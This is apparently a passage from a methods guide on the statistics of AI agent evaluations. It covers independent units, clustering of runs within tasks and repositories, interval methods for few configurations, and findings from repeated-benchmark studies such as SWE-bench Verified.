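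A new random seed on the same task gives another run, as long as the seed can affect the outcome. Reusing a seed under fully deterministic decoding only repeats the same run. If the software always does its arithmetic in the same order and the tools always return the same results, 50 such reruns must all pass or all fail. If they all pass, the evaluator still has only one independent success, for which the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for a proportion, has a lower bound of 21%. Fifty independent successes would raise that bound to 93%. The reruns do confirm that the setup is deterministic. Cached responses can accidentally have the same effect, so an evaluator who finds long transcripts that match character for character should look for a cache.

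Temperature 0 alone doesn't produce such copies because changing the order of addition can change which token scores highest. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, starts a token's score at 1.00 and adds 0.004 four times, it rounds back to 1.00 after every step. If it adds the four small numbers first, it gets 0.016, and adding 1.00 gives 1.02 after rounding. Another token with a score of 1.01 would rank higher in the first case and lower in the second. Real processors keep more digits, so the highest-scoring token changes only when two scores are nearly equal.

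An agent's tools can make repeated runs differ even if the model's token scores never vary. A command may print the current time, a test suite may run its tests in random order, or a download may fail. Repeated runs at temperature 0 on an ordinary server therefore count as separate runs.

### Tasks that are related

Ten paraphrases of a request to fix one bug can count as ten units or as one, depending on the claim. If the claim is about how the agent handles that bug across different wordings of the request, they count as ten. They are better evidence if ten people wrote them than if one person or model produced all ten in one sitting, since one writer's versions probably resemble each other. For a claim about other bugs, the paraphrases count as one, because the agent has to find and fix the same fault each time.

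Issues from one repository are separate units for a claim about that repository's issues, but they count as one unit for a claim about other repositories. A fork is a copy of a repository that other developers continue separately, so two forks have different names and owners but may share nearly all their code. The evaluator should count a repository and its recent forks as one unit. It is reasonable to count forks separately if they split many years ago and now have little in common. Projects built from one starter template raise the same question. In Lazic's terms, they are like rats from the same litter, which tend to resemble each other more than rats from different litters do.

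Test cases generated from one seed scenario are related in the same way. Suppose an evaluator writes a scenario in which an agent finds a password in a configuration file, and a model then generates 100 versions with different company names, file names and programming languages. If the model generated them separately, they count as 100 units for a claim about how the agent behaves in versions of this scenario, but they are still only one unit for a claim about how it handles confidential information in general. For the general claim, ten scenarios with ten versions each would be much better evidence than 100 versions of one.

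### Runs that affect each other

Runs also stop being independent when agents communicate. Lazic and colleagues use the example of students who copy each other's answers when the examiner leaves the room. Copying reduces the variation among scores, which makes the average look more precise than it is. If the weaker students copy from the stronger ones, the average is also too high. If 20 agents share a message board while trying to fix the same bug, and one posts a working fix, 20 successes may reflect a single discovery. The unit is then the group of 20, and the evaluator needs several separate groups to estimate how often a group succeeds. Counts of agents in incident reports need the same caution.

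Agents can influence each other even if they never run at the same time. If one run reads a file that an earlier run left in a shared folder, or a memory feature carries notes from one to the other, the two runs aren't independent. When the claim is about an agent that learns from its earlier attempts, the unit is the whole sequence of runs, starting from an empty memory.

Runs in one server session share conditions even when no information passes between them. Lazic and colleagues compare injecting each animal with a drug to putting the drug in a cage's drinking water. An accidentally doubled dose affects one animal if it is injected, but the whole cage if it is in the water. Similarly, a wrong memory limit on a server would affect every run in the session. For a claim about how the agent performs on any ordinary day, the evaluator should count sessions, just as cell biologists who repeat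 an experiment on several days count days.

This matters most when each of two agents has its own session. Hurlbert imagines a researcher who has eight aquariums on a bench and adds the pesticide DDT to the four on the left. Someone leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde at the other end for an afternoon, and the researcher wrongly concludes that DDT stimulates photosynthesis in plankton. According to Lazic, when such a comparison has ten measurements in each group and an ICC of 0.30 within groups, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time can give them 37% of the time. Krishnamachari advises shuffling the order of the trials, so that one method doesn't get all the morning runs and the other all the afternoon runs. An evaluator can do this with almost no extra work by alternating the two agents within each session.

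### Several models on the same tasks

Each task belongs to one repository, so tasks are nested within repositories. Usually every model attempts every task, so models and tasks are crossed. If three models attempt the same four tasks, there are 12 combinations of model and task, but still only three models and four tasks. The 12 results aren't independent, because an unusually easy task raises all three models' scores.

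Crossing is still the better design for comparing models, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. Lazic and colleagues recommend it for animal experiments for the same reason. When a researcher splits each litter between the treatments, the analysis can estimate and remove the differences between litters.

Three versions of one developer's model probably share training data and methods, so they are weaker evidence about models in general than three models from different developers. Nobody draws models at random from a defined population, so it is usually better to name the models tested than to generalise from them.

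### An audit of 240 runs

A hypothetical evaluation tests three models, each with two prompts, on four tasks, two from each of two repositories. This gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 configurations. Each is run ten times, for a total of 240 runs.

| What the claim covers | What to count | Number |
|---|---|---|
| These tasks, with these models and prompts | Runs | 240, with 10 per configuration |
| Other tasks in these two repositories | Tasks | 4 |
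| Other repositories | Repositories | 2 |
| Other models | Models | 3 at most |
| Other prompts | Prompts | 2 |

A claim about one model on these tasks rests on 80 runs, and a claim about one model with one prompt on one task rests on ten. A claim about other tasks rests on only four tasks, because rewording a task with a second prompt or giving it to another of the three models doesn't create a new task. If a claim generalises in two directions at once, for example to other models and other repositories, it needs a separate count for each, here three models and two repositories, because adding more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of the other.

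To see the effect on precision, we can reuse the invented split of variance from the earlier example, with a success rate of 30%. Of the variance, 20% is between repositories, 54% between tasks within a repository and 26% between runs. We also assume that the three models and two prompts have the same success rate on any given task. The standard error of the overall average is then 1.5 points for these four tasks, 17 points for all tasks in the two repositories and 22 points for tasks in other repositories. The formula that treats all 240 runs as independent gives 3.0 points, which is wrong for all three. Using only one model and one prompt would cut the evaluation to 40 runs but raise the standard error for other repositories only from 22.3 to 22.5 points.

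The audit should also cover what doesn't vary. If the evaluator launched all 240 runs with one harness in one session, the evaluation provides no way to estimate how much the results would change with another harness or on another day.

### Eight templates and 40 answers

In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) reports an evaluation in which the count of independent units changes how much one can conclude. This non-coding study tests whether a language model will refuse to act on an analysis whose evidence doesn't support its conclusion, for example because the analysis ignores people who didn't answer a survey. Yin compared an ordinary model with a version trained to notice such faults. Each version produced 20 answers for each of eight task templates, 160 in total, and two separate model sessions rated 40 answers from each version. The ordinary model refused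 correctly in 10 of its 40 rated answers, and the trained model did so in all 40.

The abstract gives a 95% lower bound of 91.2% on the trained model's success rate, which is the Wilson bound for 40 successes in 40 independent trials. But an appendix describes the 40 answers as "repeated generations from 8 templates, not 40 independent tasks" and says the intervals don't account for clustering by template. Eight successes in eight independent trials would give a lower bound of only 68%.

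The improvement looks real for these templates. If the 40 rated answers included five from each template, the ordinary model, with ten correct refusals, could have scored five out of five on at most two templates. The trained model would then have done better on at least six of the eight and worse on none. It is much less clear how far the result extends to other kinds of faulty evidence. Yin took the training examples from the same task families as the eight templates, and the only items explicitly held out from training were five sound claims that the model should accept. The evaluation therefore has no independent units for testing a claim about kinds of fault that the model hadn't seen in training.

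### What to report

Readers can do their own count if the report gives the number at every level. *Reporting animal research*, a guide to the ARRIVE 2.0 guidelines for animal studies, includes a model sentence that does this. It defines *n* as the number of animals and then gives five recordings per brain slice, at most three slices per animal and six animals per group. For the audit above, one line is enough:

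The evaluation tested 3 models with 2 prompts on 4 tasks, running each combination 10 times with a new random seed each time, for a total of 240 runs. The evaluators chose 2 tasks from each of 2 repositories. All runs used the same harness and took place in one server session, and none were excluded.

The evaluators should state in the line how they chose the tasks, because four randomly drawn tasks support different claims from four hand-picked ones. They should also state whether runs shared any files or memory. If *n* has more than one meaning in a report, they should define it each time. *Generation of ST6GAL1/ST3GAL4 double-knockout Landrace pigs with reduced respiratory sialylated glycans* (2026) uses *n* = 3 throughout, but defines this as three pigs in some tests and, in others, as three separate procedures on different days with the same cell strains.

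The wording of each result should match its count. Suppose 72 of the 240 runs succeed, and the success rates on the four tasks are 5%, 20%, 35% and 60%, with the two lower rates in the first repository.

- For the runs, the evaluators can write: "On these four tasks, 72 of 240 runs succeeded (30%)."
- For the tasks, they can write: "Success rates on the four tasks ranged from 5% to 60%." This also warns the reader that a fifth task could turn out very differently.
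- For the repositories, they can write: "The average success rate was 12.5% in one repository and 47.5% in the other." They shouldn't describe either repository as typical.
- For the models, they should give the names and versions and report each model's results separately.

The evaluation included three models and four bugs, with 240 runs in total. Reporting the result as "Coding agents fix 30% of bugs (*n* = 240)" would be wrong, because the sentence is about agents and bugs, and 240 is the number of runs.

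## Intervals and tests for a handful of configurations

Suppose an evaluator draws six tasks at random, runs one agent ten times on each with the same harness and prompt, and gets success rates of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0. The agent has succeeded in 23 of 60 runs, or 38%. The estimated ICC is about 0.73, so for a claim about the population of tasks the 60 runs are worth about eight independent ones. The evaluator wants a 95% interval for the population rate, and the answer depends heavily on the method:

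| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wilson interval on 60 pooled runs | 27% to 51% |
| Clustered standard error times 1.96 | 5% to 71% |
| Resampling whole configurations | 7% to 72% |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | 17% to 70% |
| t-interval on six averages | −9% to 86% |
| Sign flips on six averages | 0% to 100% |

### The pooled interval and the t-interval

The pooled Wilson interval treats the 60 runs as independent draws with one common success rate, an assumption these data almost rule out. An agent with a 38% chance of success on every task would succeed in all ten runs on about one task in 15,000, but the agent tested here did so on one of six. For a claim about only these six tasks, the pooled interval is too wide, and a rough interval would be 32% to 45%.

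The t-interval uses each task's success rate as a single observation. The six rates have a standard deviation of 45 points, and dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 18.5 points. The evaluator multiplies this by 2.57, taken from the t-distribution, instead of the 1.96 used for large samples, because a standard deviation estimated from only six numbers is very uncertain. The result is 38% plus or minus 48 points.

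This method counts the right units, but it assumes that the average of six success rates roughly follows a bell curve. Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, and most of these are near one end or the other, which is why the lower limit is −9%. The evaluator can cut the interval off at 0%, since no true rate is lower than that.

### Miller's clustered standard error

Miller recommends a clustered standard error for questions that come in related groups. It also works for repeated runs of one configuration:

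clustered SE = √[ SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) ]

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *s̄* is the overall average, and SE is the usual standard error for *n* independent runs. The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs from the same configuration. A pair adds a positive amount if both runs succeeded or both failed, and a negative amount if one succeeded and the other failed. If runs of the same configuration are no more alike than runs of different configurations, these amounts roughly cancel and the formula gives the usual standard error.

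In the example, SE² is 0.0040 and the pairs add 0.0246, so the clustered standard error is 16.9 points, compared with 6.3 from the usual formula.

The formula works best with many clusters. Miller applied it to a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, and the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. With only six clusters, the standard error is too small because the formula in effect divides the sum of the squared deviations of the six averages by six, while an unbiased variance estimate divides by five. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 instead of 2.57 narrows the interval further. If every configuration has the same number of runs, correcting both problems changes the interval from 5% to 71% into almost exactly the t-interval.

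To compare two agents on the same tasks, the evaluator can apply the formula to the differences between their scores. Miller gives this version too.

### Resampling whole configurations

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the observed one. For a claim about other tasks, the evaluator should draw six configurations with replacement, keep all ten runs of each together, and compute the average. After thousands of repetitions, the 95% interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. Drawing individual runs instead would roughly reproduce the pooled interval.

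Six configurations allow only 6⁶, or 46,656, equally likely draws, so we can enumerate them all. The resulting interval is 7% to 72%. It can't extend below 0% or above 100%, but it has the same weakness as Miller's formula, because the resampled averages also have a standard deviation of 16.9 points. If the agent had failed all 60 runs, every resampled average would be zero and the interval would have no width.

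### Random signs

Another option is the wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron and colleagues proposed in 2008 and which is popular for data with few clusters. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, discussed below, writes out the version for an average, in which each cluster gets a random sign. To test whether the population rate could be some value *μ*₀, such as 50%, the evaluator does the following:

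1. Compute the average, its clustered standard error, and *t*, which is the average minus *μ*₀, divided by the standard error.
2. Subtract *μ*₀ from the result of every run.
3. For each configuration, draw +1 or −1 with equal chances and multiply all of that configuration's deviations by it.
4. Add *μ*₀ back, then recompute the average, the standard error and *t* from the altered data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which *t* is at least as far from zero as in the real data.
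6. To get a 95% interval, test many values of *μ*₀ and keep those with a p-value above 0.05.

The full name is "wild cluster bootstrap-t", because step 4 recomputes *t* and not just the average. For a plain average with equal numbers of runs, recomputing *t* makes no difference, because flipping signs leaves the squared deviations unchanged and so a larger average deviation always gives a larger *t*. The procedure is then a sign-flip test on the configurations' averages, and a computer can try all 2ᴺ sign patterns for *N* configurations instead of drawing them at random.

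Sign flips are easiest to justify when comparing two agents. Suppose a new agent beats an old one on five tasks, by 10, 20, 20, 30 and 40 points. If the agents were interchangeable, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so all 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns would be equally likely. Only the all-positive and all-negative patterns give an average as far from zero as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

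No result on five tasks can give a two-sided p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625, even if the new agent succeeds in every run and the old one in none. Extra runs measure the five differences more precisely, but there are still only 32 possible combinations of signs. Six tasks can give 2/64, or 0.031, but only if all six differences have the same sign. A single tie or one small difference in the other direction raises this to 0.0625. With seven tasks, the p-value can still be 4/128, or 0.031, with one small difference in the other direction. A one-sided test on five tasks could give 1/32, but the evaluator would have to choose the direction before seeing the data.

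For the single agent in the table, a test on six tasks can reject *μ*₀ at the 5% level only if all six success rates are on the same side of *μ*₀. The 95% interval therefore runs from the lowest rate to the highest, here 0% to 100%. The method also assumes that task success rates are spread symmetrically around the population rate, which is implausible for an agent that fails on most tasks and always succeeds on a few.

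According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the only known analysis of the wild cluster bootstrap with a small, fixed number of clusters is by Canay and colleagues (2021). Their guarantee appears to require that any other variables in the regression have similar distributions in every cluster. This requirement applies to a regression that adjusts for task length, but not to a plain average, which has no other variables. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the method can fail even with many clusters if the clusters' totals have infinite variance. Totals from ten pass-or-fail runs can't have infinite variance because they always lie between 0 and 10.

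### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model starts from an explicit assumption about how configurations differ and updates it with the data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use a model with two unknowns, the population rate *θ* and a parameter *d* that controls how similar the configurations are. Each configuration's rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with mean *θ* and variance *θ*(1 − *θ*)/(*d* + 1). The ICC is 1/(*d* + 1), so a small *d* means configurations differ greatly.

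The model also needs a prior for each unknown, which is a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data. Bowyer and colleagues give *θ* a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 and *d* an exponential distribution with mean 1, which corresponds to a median ICC of 0.59. Their program draws 10,000 pairs of *θ* and *d* from the priors and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts. The interval is the range of *θ* that holds the middle 95% of the weight, which is about 17% to 70% for the six tasks.

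With only six configurations, the prior for *d* matters. Fixing *d* close to 0 gives an interval of 19% to 74% for the six tasks, while fixing it at a very large value gives 27% to 51%, the same as the pooled Wilson interval. A prior that only favoured large values would have less influence here, because six such different success rates are strong evidence against a large *d*.

With one configuration, the data can't correct the prior in this way. For 20 successes in 50 runs of a single bug, the interval is 9% to 91% when *d* is close to 0 and 28% to 54% when *d* is very large.

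The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES software also fits hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation results. An evaluator who uses it with few tasks faces the same problem and should report the interval under several priors for the variation between tasks.

### How often the intervals are right

Statisticians judge an interval method by its coverage, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. A method for 95% intervals should have 95% coverage. To measure coverage by simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions.

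The textbook interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions. For smaller tests, an exact calculation with true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives an average coverage of about 77% with ten questions and 50% with three. Coverage is so low with three questions because half of such tests end with every answer right or every answer wrong. The standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and misses the true rate. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval both stayed close to the intended coverage.

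Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in clusters. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave correct coverage on small tests, and only the hierarchical Bayesian model gave correct coverage at every size. The test favoured that model because the simulated data followed its assumptions. The result held when they drew *θ* from other distributions, but they report no simulations with a different distribution for *d*. We therefore know less about how the model performs when tasks differ in ways its prior makes unlikely.

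Pooling can fail badly. Suppose an agent always fails on 70% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, and an evaluator draws six tasks and runs each ten times. The pooled Wilson interval contains the true success rate of 30% only if exactly two of the six tasks are solvable, which happens 32% of the time. The interval based on the clustered standard error and the t-interval each contain the true rate 87% of the time. Most of their misses occur when all six tasks are unsolvable, which happens 12% of the time and again gives an interval of zero width.

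Bowyer and colleagues also tried t-intervals for the difference between two models and dismissed them as not useful. These intervals had better coverage than the textbook ones, but on small tests they were sometimes more than 100 points wide. However, a very wide interval can be the correct result when six tasks provide little information about a population, and it is then more useful than a narrow one that is often wrong.

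### How many clusters are enough

In *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller (not the Evan Miller behind the clustered formula above) explain that the standard methods are valid when the number of clusters is large, but that very many applications have too few. Tests then reject true null hypotheses too often, and intervals contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

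*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Cameron and Miller for a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. It puts the real error rate of a 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. Cameron and Miller's survey, *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (2015), covers regressions whose errors are correlated within clusters but independent between them, so even 50 clusters are enough only if they are independent of each other.

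We can check these figures in an ideal case, where every configuration has the same number of runs and the configurations' averages follow a bell curve. The third column below gives the error rate of a 5% test that uses Miller's clustered standard error and a multiplier of 1.96.

| Configurations | t multiplier | False positives with 1.96 | Smallest two-sided sign-flip p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 15% | 0.0625 |
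| 6 | 2.57 | 13% | 0.031 |
| 11 | 2.23 | 9% | 0.001 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 7% | 0.000002 |
| 50 | 2.01 | 6% | practically 0 |

In this ideal case, the t-interval has exactly 95% coverage even with five configurations. Real success rates tend to be close to 0 or 1, so all the methods can do worse than the table suggests. Cameron and Miller also warn that the problem can occur with many clusters. For example, if a benchmark covers 50 repositories but takes most of its tasks from one, its average depends mainly on that repository.

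An interval based on enough clusters to be valid can still be wide. With 20 tasks whose success rates have a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, the t-interval would extend 21 points on either side of the average.

### A framework for agents

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, apply the same reasoning to agent evaluations with three levels: scenarios, tasks within a scenario, and runs of a task. Their variance formula for one scenario is the one derived earlier, and they apply it again across scenarios, treating each scenario as a unit.

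In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu's method gave a standard error of 7.3 points, while treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5. Their framework assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that runs don't affect each other. They leave dependent runs and how to divide a budget between tasks and runs to future work.

They also compare a language model before and after extra training, on five business scenarios with about 100 tasks each. The average success rate rose in all five, by 3.9 points in retail, 8.6 in car insurance, 8.8 in consulting, 9.3 in booking and 14.5 in banking support. Even in banking support, which had the largest average gain, the success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks.

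These results give five units for a claim about other business scenarios. A t-interval on the five gains runs from about 4 to 14 points, which suggests that the training would help in similar scenarios too. A sign-flip test on the same gains gives a p-value of 0.0625, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The t-interval is more decisive because it assumes gains follow a bell curve across scenarios, an assumption that five numbers are too few to check. An evaluator should therefore choose the method before seeing the results.

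### Software

Two recent Python packages implement many of these methods. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a package that takes a table with one row per result. One function computes a bootstrap interval by resampling whole clusters. Another runs a sign-flip test, using every sign pattern if there are at most 12 items. An evaluator with repeated runs should give this test one average difference per task.

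Chandrahas checked most of the routines against another statistics package or a full enumeration, and checked the bootstrap intervals by simulating 200 datasets. That is enough to find a serious error, but the estimated coverage has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the check can't reliably distinguish 95% from 93%. None of the listed checks used few clusters, where resampling is least reliable.

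*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, which automatically chooses a method based on data type and sample size. Arawjo based the choices on simulations with fewer than 100 items and one run per item. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow almost everywhere in these simulations. For paired pass-or-fail results, no bootstrap method reached the intended coverage even with 100 items, and Arawjo strongly advises against using them on smaller samples. These results also count against resampling a handful of clusters, though the simulations didn't test that directly.

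The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would give no interval for the six tasks. For data with repeated runs, it reports the ICC and adapts the Wilson interval and another standard interval for paired differences. Arawjo leaves validating these multi-run intervals to future work.

Neither paper tests coverage for an evaluation with a few tasks and many runs of each. The t-interval on the tasks' success rates, cut off at 0% and 100%, is a reasonable default for such an evaluation, unless the rates are all equal, which gives the interval no width. The evaluator should print the individual rates next to the interval. In the example, readers would learn more from seeing that the agent nearly always succeeded on two tasks and rarely or never on three than from any of the intervals in the first table.

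## Experiments that repeat whole benchmarks

The choice between adding runs and adding tasks depends on how large *B* and *W* are for real agents. The evidence on their sizes comes from researchers who ran many tasks several times each.

### Ten repetitions of SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures. They ran all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of the 12 combinations, for a total of 60,000 runs. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for agentic coding) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each pass through the 500 tasks produces one score of the kind that appears on a leaderboard.

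The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations. This gap tends to grow as sweeps are added, so the standard deviation is a better measure of spread. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If two identical agents each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and get one sweep each, their scores will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. A reported gain of 2 or 3 points from single sweeps is therefore weak evidence of an improvement, even on the same 500 tasks.

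Lowering the temperature to 0 did not remove the spread. In four of the six pairings of model and harness, the standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 than at the default setting, and in the other two it was unchanged. The lower temperature did change how many tasks some agents solved. In a simple harness called nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 stayed at about 64%.

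Ten scores give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For an estimate of 1.5 points, the 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.7, so the data show that the spread persists at temperature 0 but don't show that it grows. The results on individual tasks contain much more information. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs of each, estimates of the run-to-run variance from the five total scores were about 500 times as variable as estimates from the individual questions.

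Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many sweeps each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given improvement at the 5% level:

sweeps per agent = 2 × (2.8 × *σ* / *Δ*)²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation between sweeps and *Δ* is the improvement. With *σ* at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine sweeps, or 4,500 runs, per agent. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 sweeps.

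This formula includes only run-to-run noise and treats the 500 tasks as fixed. Nine sweeps are therefore enough to detect a 2-point improvement on these tasks, but may not be enough to detect one across similar tasks. Suppose the new agent's true advantage averages 2 points over a large population of tasks but varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. The choice of 500 tasks then contributes a standard error of 0.9 points, which combines with the 0.7 points left after nine sweeps to reduce the chance of detecting the improvement from 80% to about 42%. Unlimited sweeps would raise it only to 61%.

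The agents in this experiment solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks. The standard deviation between sweeps is smaller for agents that solve nearly all of them, and at a success rate of 95% it can't exceed about 1 point.

### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

Zhou and colleagues calculated intervals for both kinds of claim from the same data. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. LeetCode's judge checked whether each of the 15,840 programs was correct.

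With the more detailed prompt, the median ICC was 0.744 (range 0.59 to 0.95), excluding two models whose settings were not comparable with the rest. With a minimal prompt, the median was 0.774, so this change of wording barely affected the split of variance.

GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, and the interval that pools all 495 runs is 8.6 points wide. Resampling whole problems gives a width of 18.2 points, which is appropriate for a claim about new problems of this kind. For a claim about this fixed set of 99 problems, the width should be 4.1 points. Across models, the pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. In simulated data based on three of the models, the pooled 95% interval contained the population rate only 60% to 72% of the time, but it nearly always contained the rate on the fixed set.

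More runs could narrow the wide intervals only a little. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest ratio of run-to-run variance to between-problem variance, and by 2% for Qwen-Turbo, which had the lowest.

Zhou and colleagues ranked the models by score, and 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models were statistically indistinguishable at the 95% level. The other three pairs were about 7 to 8 points apart, while none of the 12 was more than 5.5 points apart. These comparisons concern how the models would do on new problems. The evidence about which model did better on the 99 problems tested is firmer, because roughly half of the 12 gaps are more than twice their run-to-run standard error.

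The model gave single responses at a temperature of 0.3, without tools or a repository, so the figures may not apply to agents. Zhou and colleagues also used the newest available problems instead of a random sample, and they call the idea of a wider population an idealisation.

### How the variance divides for agents

The results of experiments with agents are similar, but vary more between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues report the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in five runs and the share it solves in all five. For DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, these were 52.9% and 15.5%, so 37% of tasks had mixed results. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, they were 76.2% and 49.1%, so 27% had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues found mixed results on only about 20% of their problems. If the success rates of tasks follow a beta distribution, the two agents' figures correspond to ICCs of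 about 0.6 and 0.7.

The small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* falls in the same range, with 34% of the variance within tasks. Its success counts on each task had a correlation of 0.92 between its two sessions. It failed 83 tasks (65%) in all eight runs, and nearly all of these were beyond it. Two modified versions of the agent made eight more attempts at each task between them and succeeded in 10 of 664 runs. The original eight failures alone would not have shown this, because an agent with a 10% chance of success on a task would still fail eight times in a row 43% of the time.

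Mustahsan and colleagues measured ICCs outside coding, with far more repetition. They ran 64 attempts at each question in GAIA, which tests research and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and at each of 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents.

| Test | Tasks × runs | ICC | Most that repeats can narrow the interval for new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, two agents | 500 × 10 | about 0.6 and 0.7 | 23% and 16% |
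| LeetCode, 14 models | 99 × 5 | 0.59 to 0.95 | 23% to 2% |
| Repository issues, one small agent | 128 × 8 | about 0.66 | 19% |
| GAIA, two models at three levels | 165 × 64 | 0.30 to 0.77 | 45% to 12% |
| FRAMES, eight set-ups | 50 × 64 | 0.50 to 0.74 | 30% to 14% |

The last column compares unlimited runs with one run per task. The lowest ICC, 0.304, was for GPT-4o with web search on the hardest level of GAIA, where it succeeded in 6.6% of runs. Its 1,664 runs on 26 questions provided about as much evidence as 83 independent runs. GPT-5 with web search had an ICC of 0.629 on the same questions, so its 1,664 runs provided only about as much evidence as 41 independent runs. An ICC measured for one agent is therefore an unreliable estimate of another agent's, even on the same tasks.

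Mustahsan and colleagues' ICC estimates fell as they added runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimate was 0.428 with two runs per question and 0.304 with 64. They concluded that a stable estimate takes 8 to 16 runs on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. Most of the fall comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the question averages as *B* without subtracting the run-to-run noise in those averages. With that noise subtracted, their two-run and 64-run estimates agree to within 0.02 in five of the six combinations of model and level. The exception is GPT-4o on the hardest level, where the estimate is 0.20 with two runs and 0.30 with 64. This supports the advice of Zhou and colleagues to begin with a pilot of two or three runs per task.

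The paper also claims that an accuracy gain in one component of a larger system is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. But the ICC alone doesn't measure consistency. For example, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs on every task has an ICC of 0. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with web search had the highest accuracy (77%) and the lowest ICC (0.50), compared with 64% and 0.74 for GPT-4o with web search. GPT-5's run-to-run variance was somewhat higher, but its variance between questions was only half as large, which can happen simply because a better model gets most questions right. Readers need *W* itself to judge consistency.

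### Why comparing agents is different

Zhou and colleagues advise that, after a pilot, evaluators spend the remaining budget on new problems. Wang finds that run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and recommends averaging over more runs. The two recommendations need not conflict, because the first is mainly about estimating one model's success rate and the second is about the difference between two models that answer the same questions.

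Suppose two agents attempt the same *N* tasks, *R* times each, and have the same *B* and *W*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their success rates across tasks. Then

variance of the difference = [2*B*(1 − *ρ*) + 2*W* / *R*] / *N*

If the same tasks are hard for both agents, *ρ* is close to 1 and the first term nearly vanishes, while the second stays the same.

With one run per task, run-to-run noise is the larger term whenever *ρ* exceeds 1 − *W*/*B*. At the median ICC that Zhou and colleagues measured, this threshold is about 0.66. So even when the models' success rates depend mostly on the choice of problems, the differences between those rates can depend mostly on run-to-run noise. Wang's data fit a pattern of success rates with an ICC of 0.5, where any positive correlation exceeds the threshold.

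Wang illustrates the benefit with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level if the analyst ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem. Pairing the results or averaging over many answers lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

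Which source of error is larger depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short Python programs, it was run-to-run noise at temperature 0.8 and the choice of questions at 0.2. The total error was about the same at both temperatures, in line with Miller's argument against setting the temperature to 0.

The following table shows the results of both variance formulas for two versions of one agent, with a success rate of 30%, an ICC of 0.74 and a correlation of 0.95 between the versions' task success rates.

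| Tasks × runs, for each agent | Standard error of one agent's rate | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 4.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 × 5 | 4.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 × unlimited | 3.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 500 × 1 | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |

Going from one run to five on the same 100 tasks hardly improves the estimate of either agent's success rate, but it nearly halves the error in the estimated difference between them. Running 500 tasks once each would take the same number of runs and improve on both estimates, by a lot for the success rates but only a little for the difference. When new tasks are expensive to build, repeating the existing ones is often the better way to compare two similar agents, though it is a poor way to estimate either one's success rate.

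Repeats help less as the agents become less alike. If the correlation in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.95, five runs of each of the 100 tasks would give a standard error of 4.2 points for the difference, compared with 5.1 points for one run of each.

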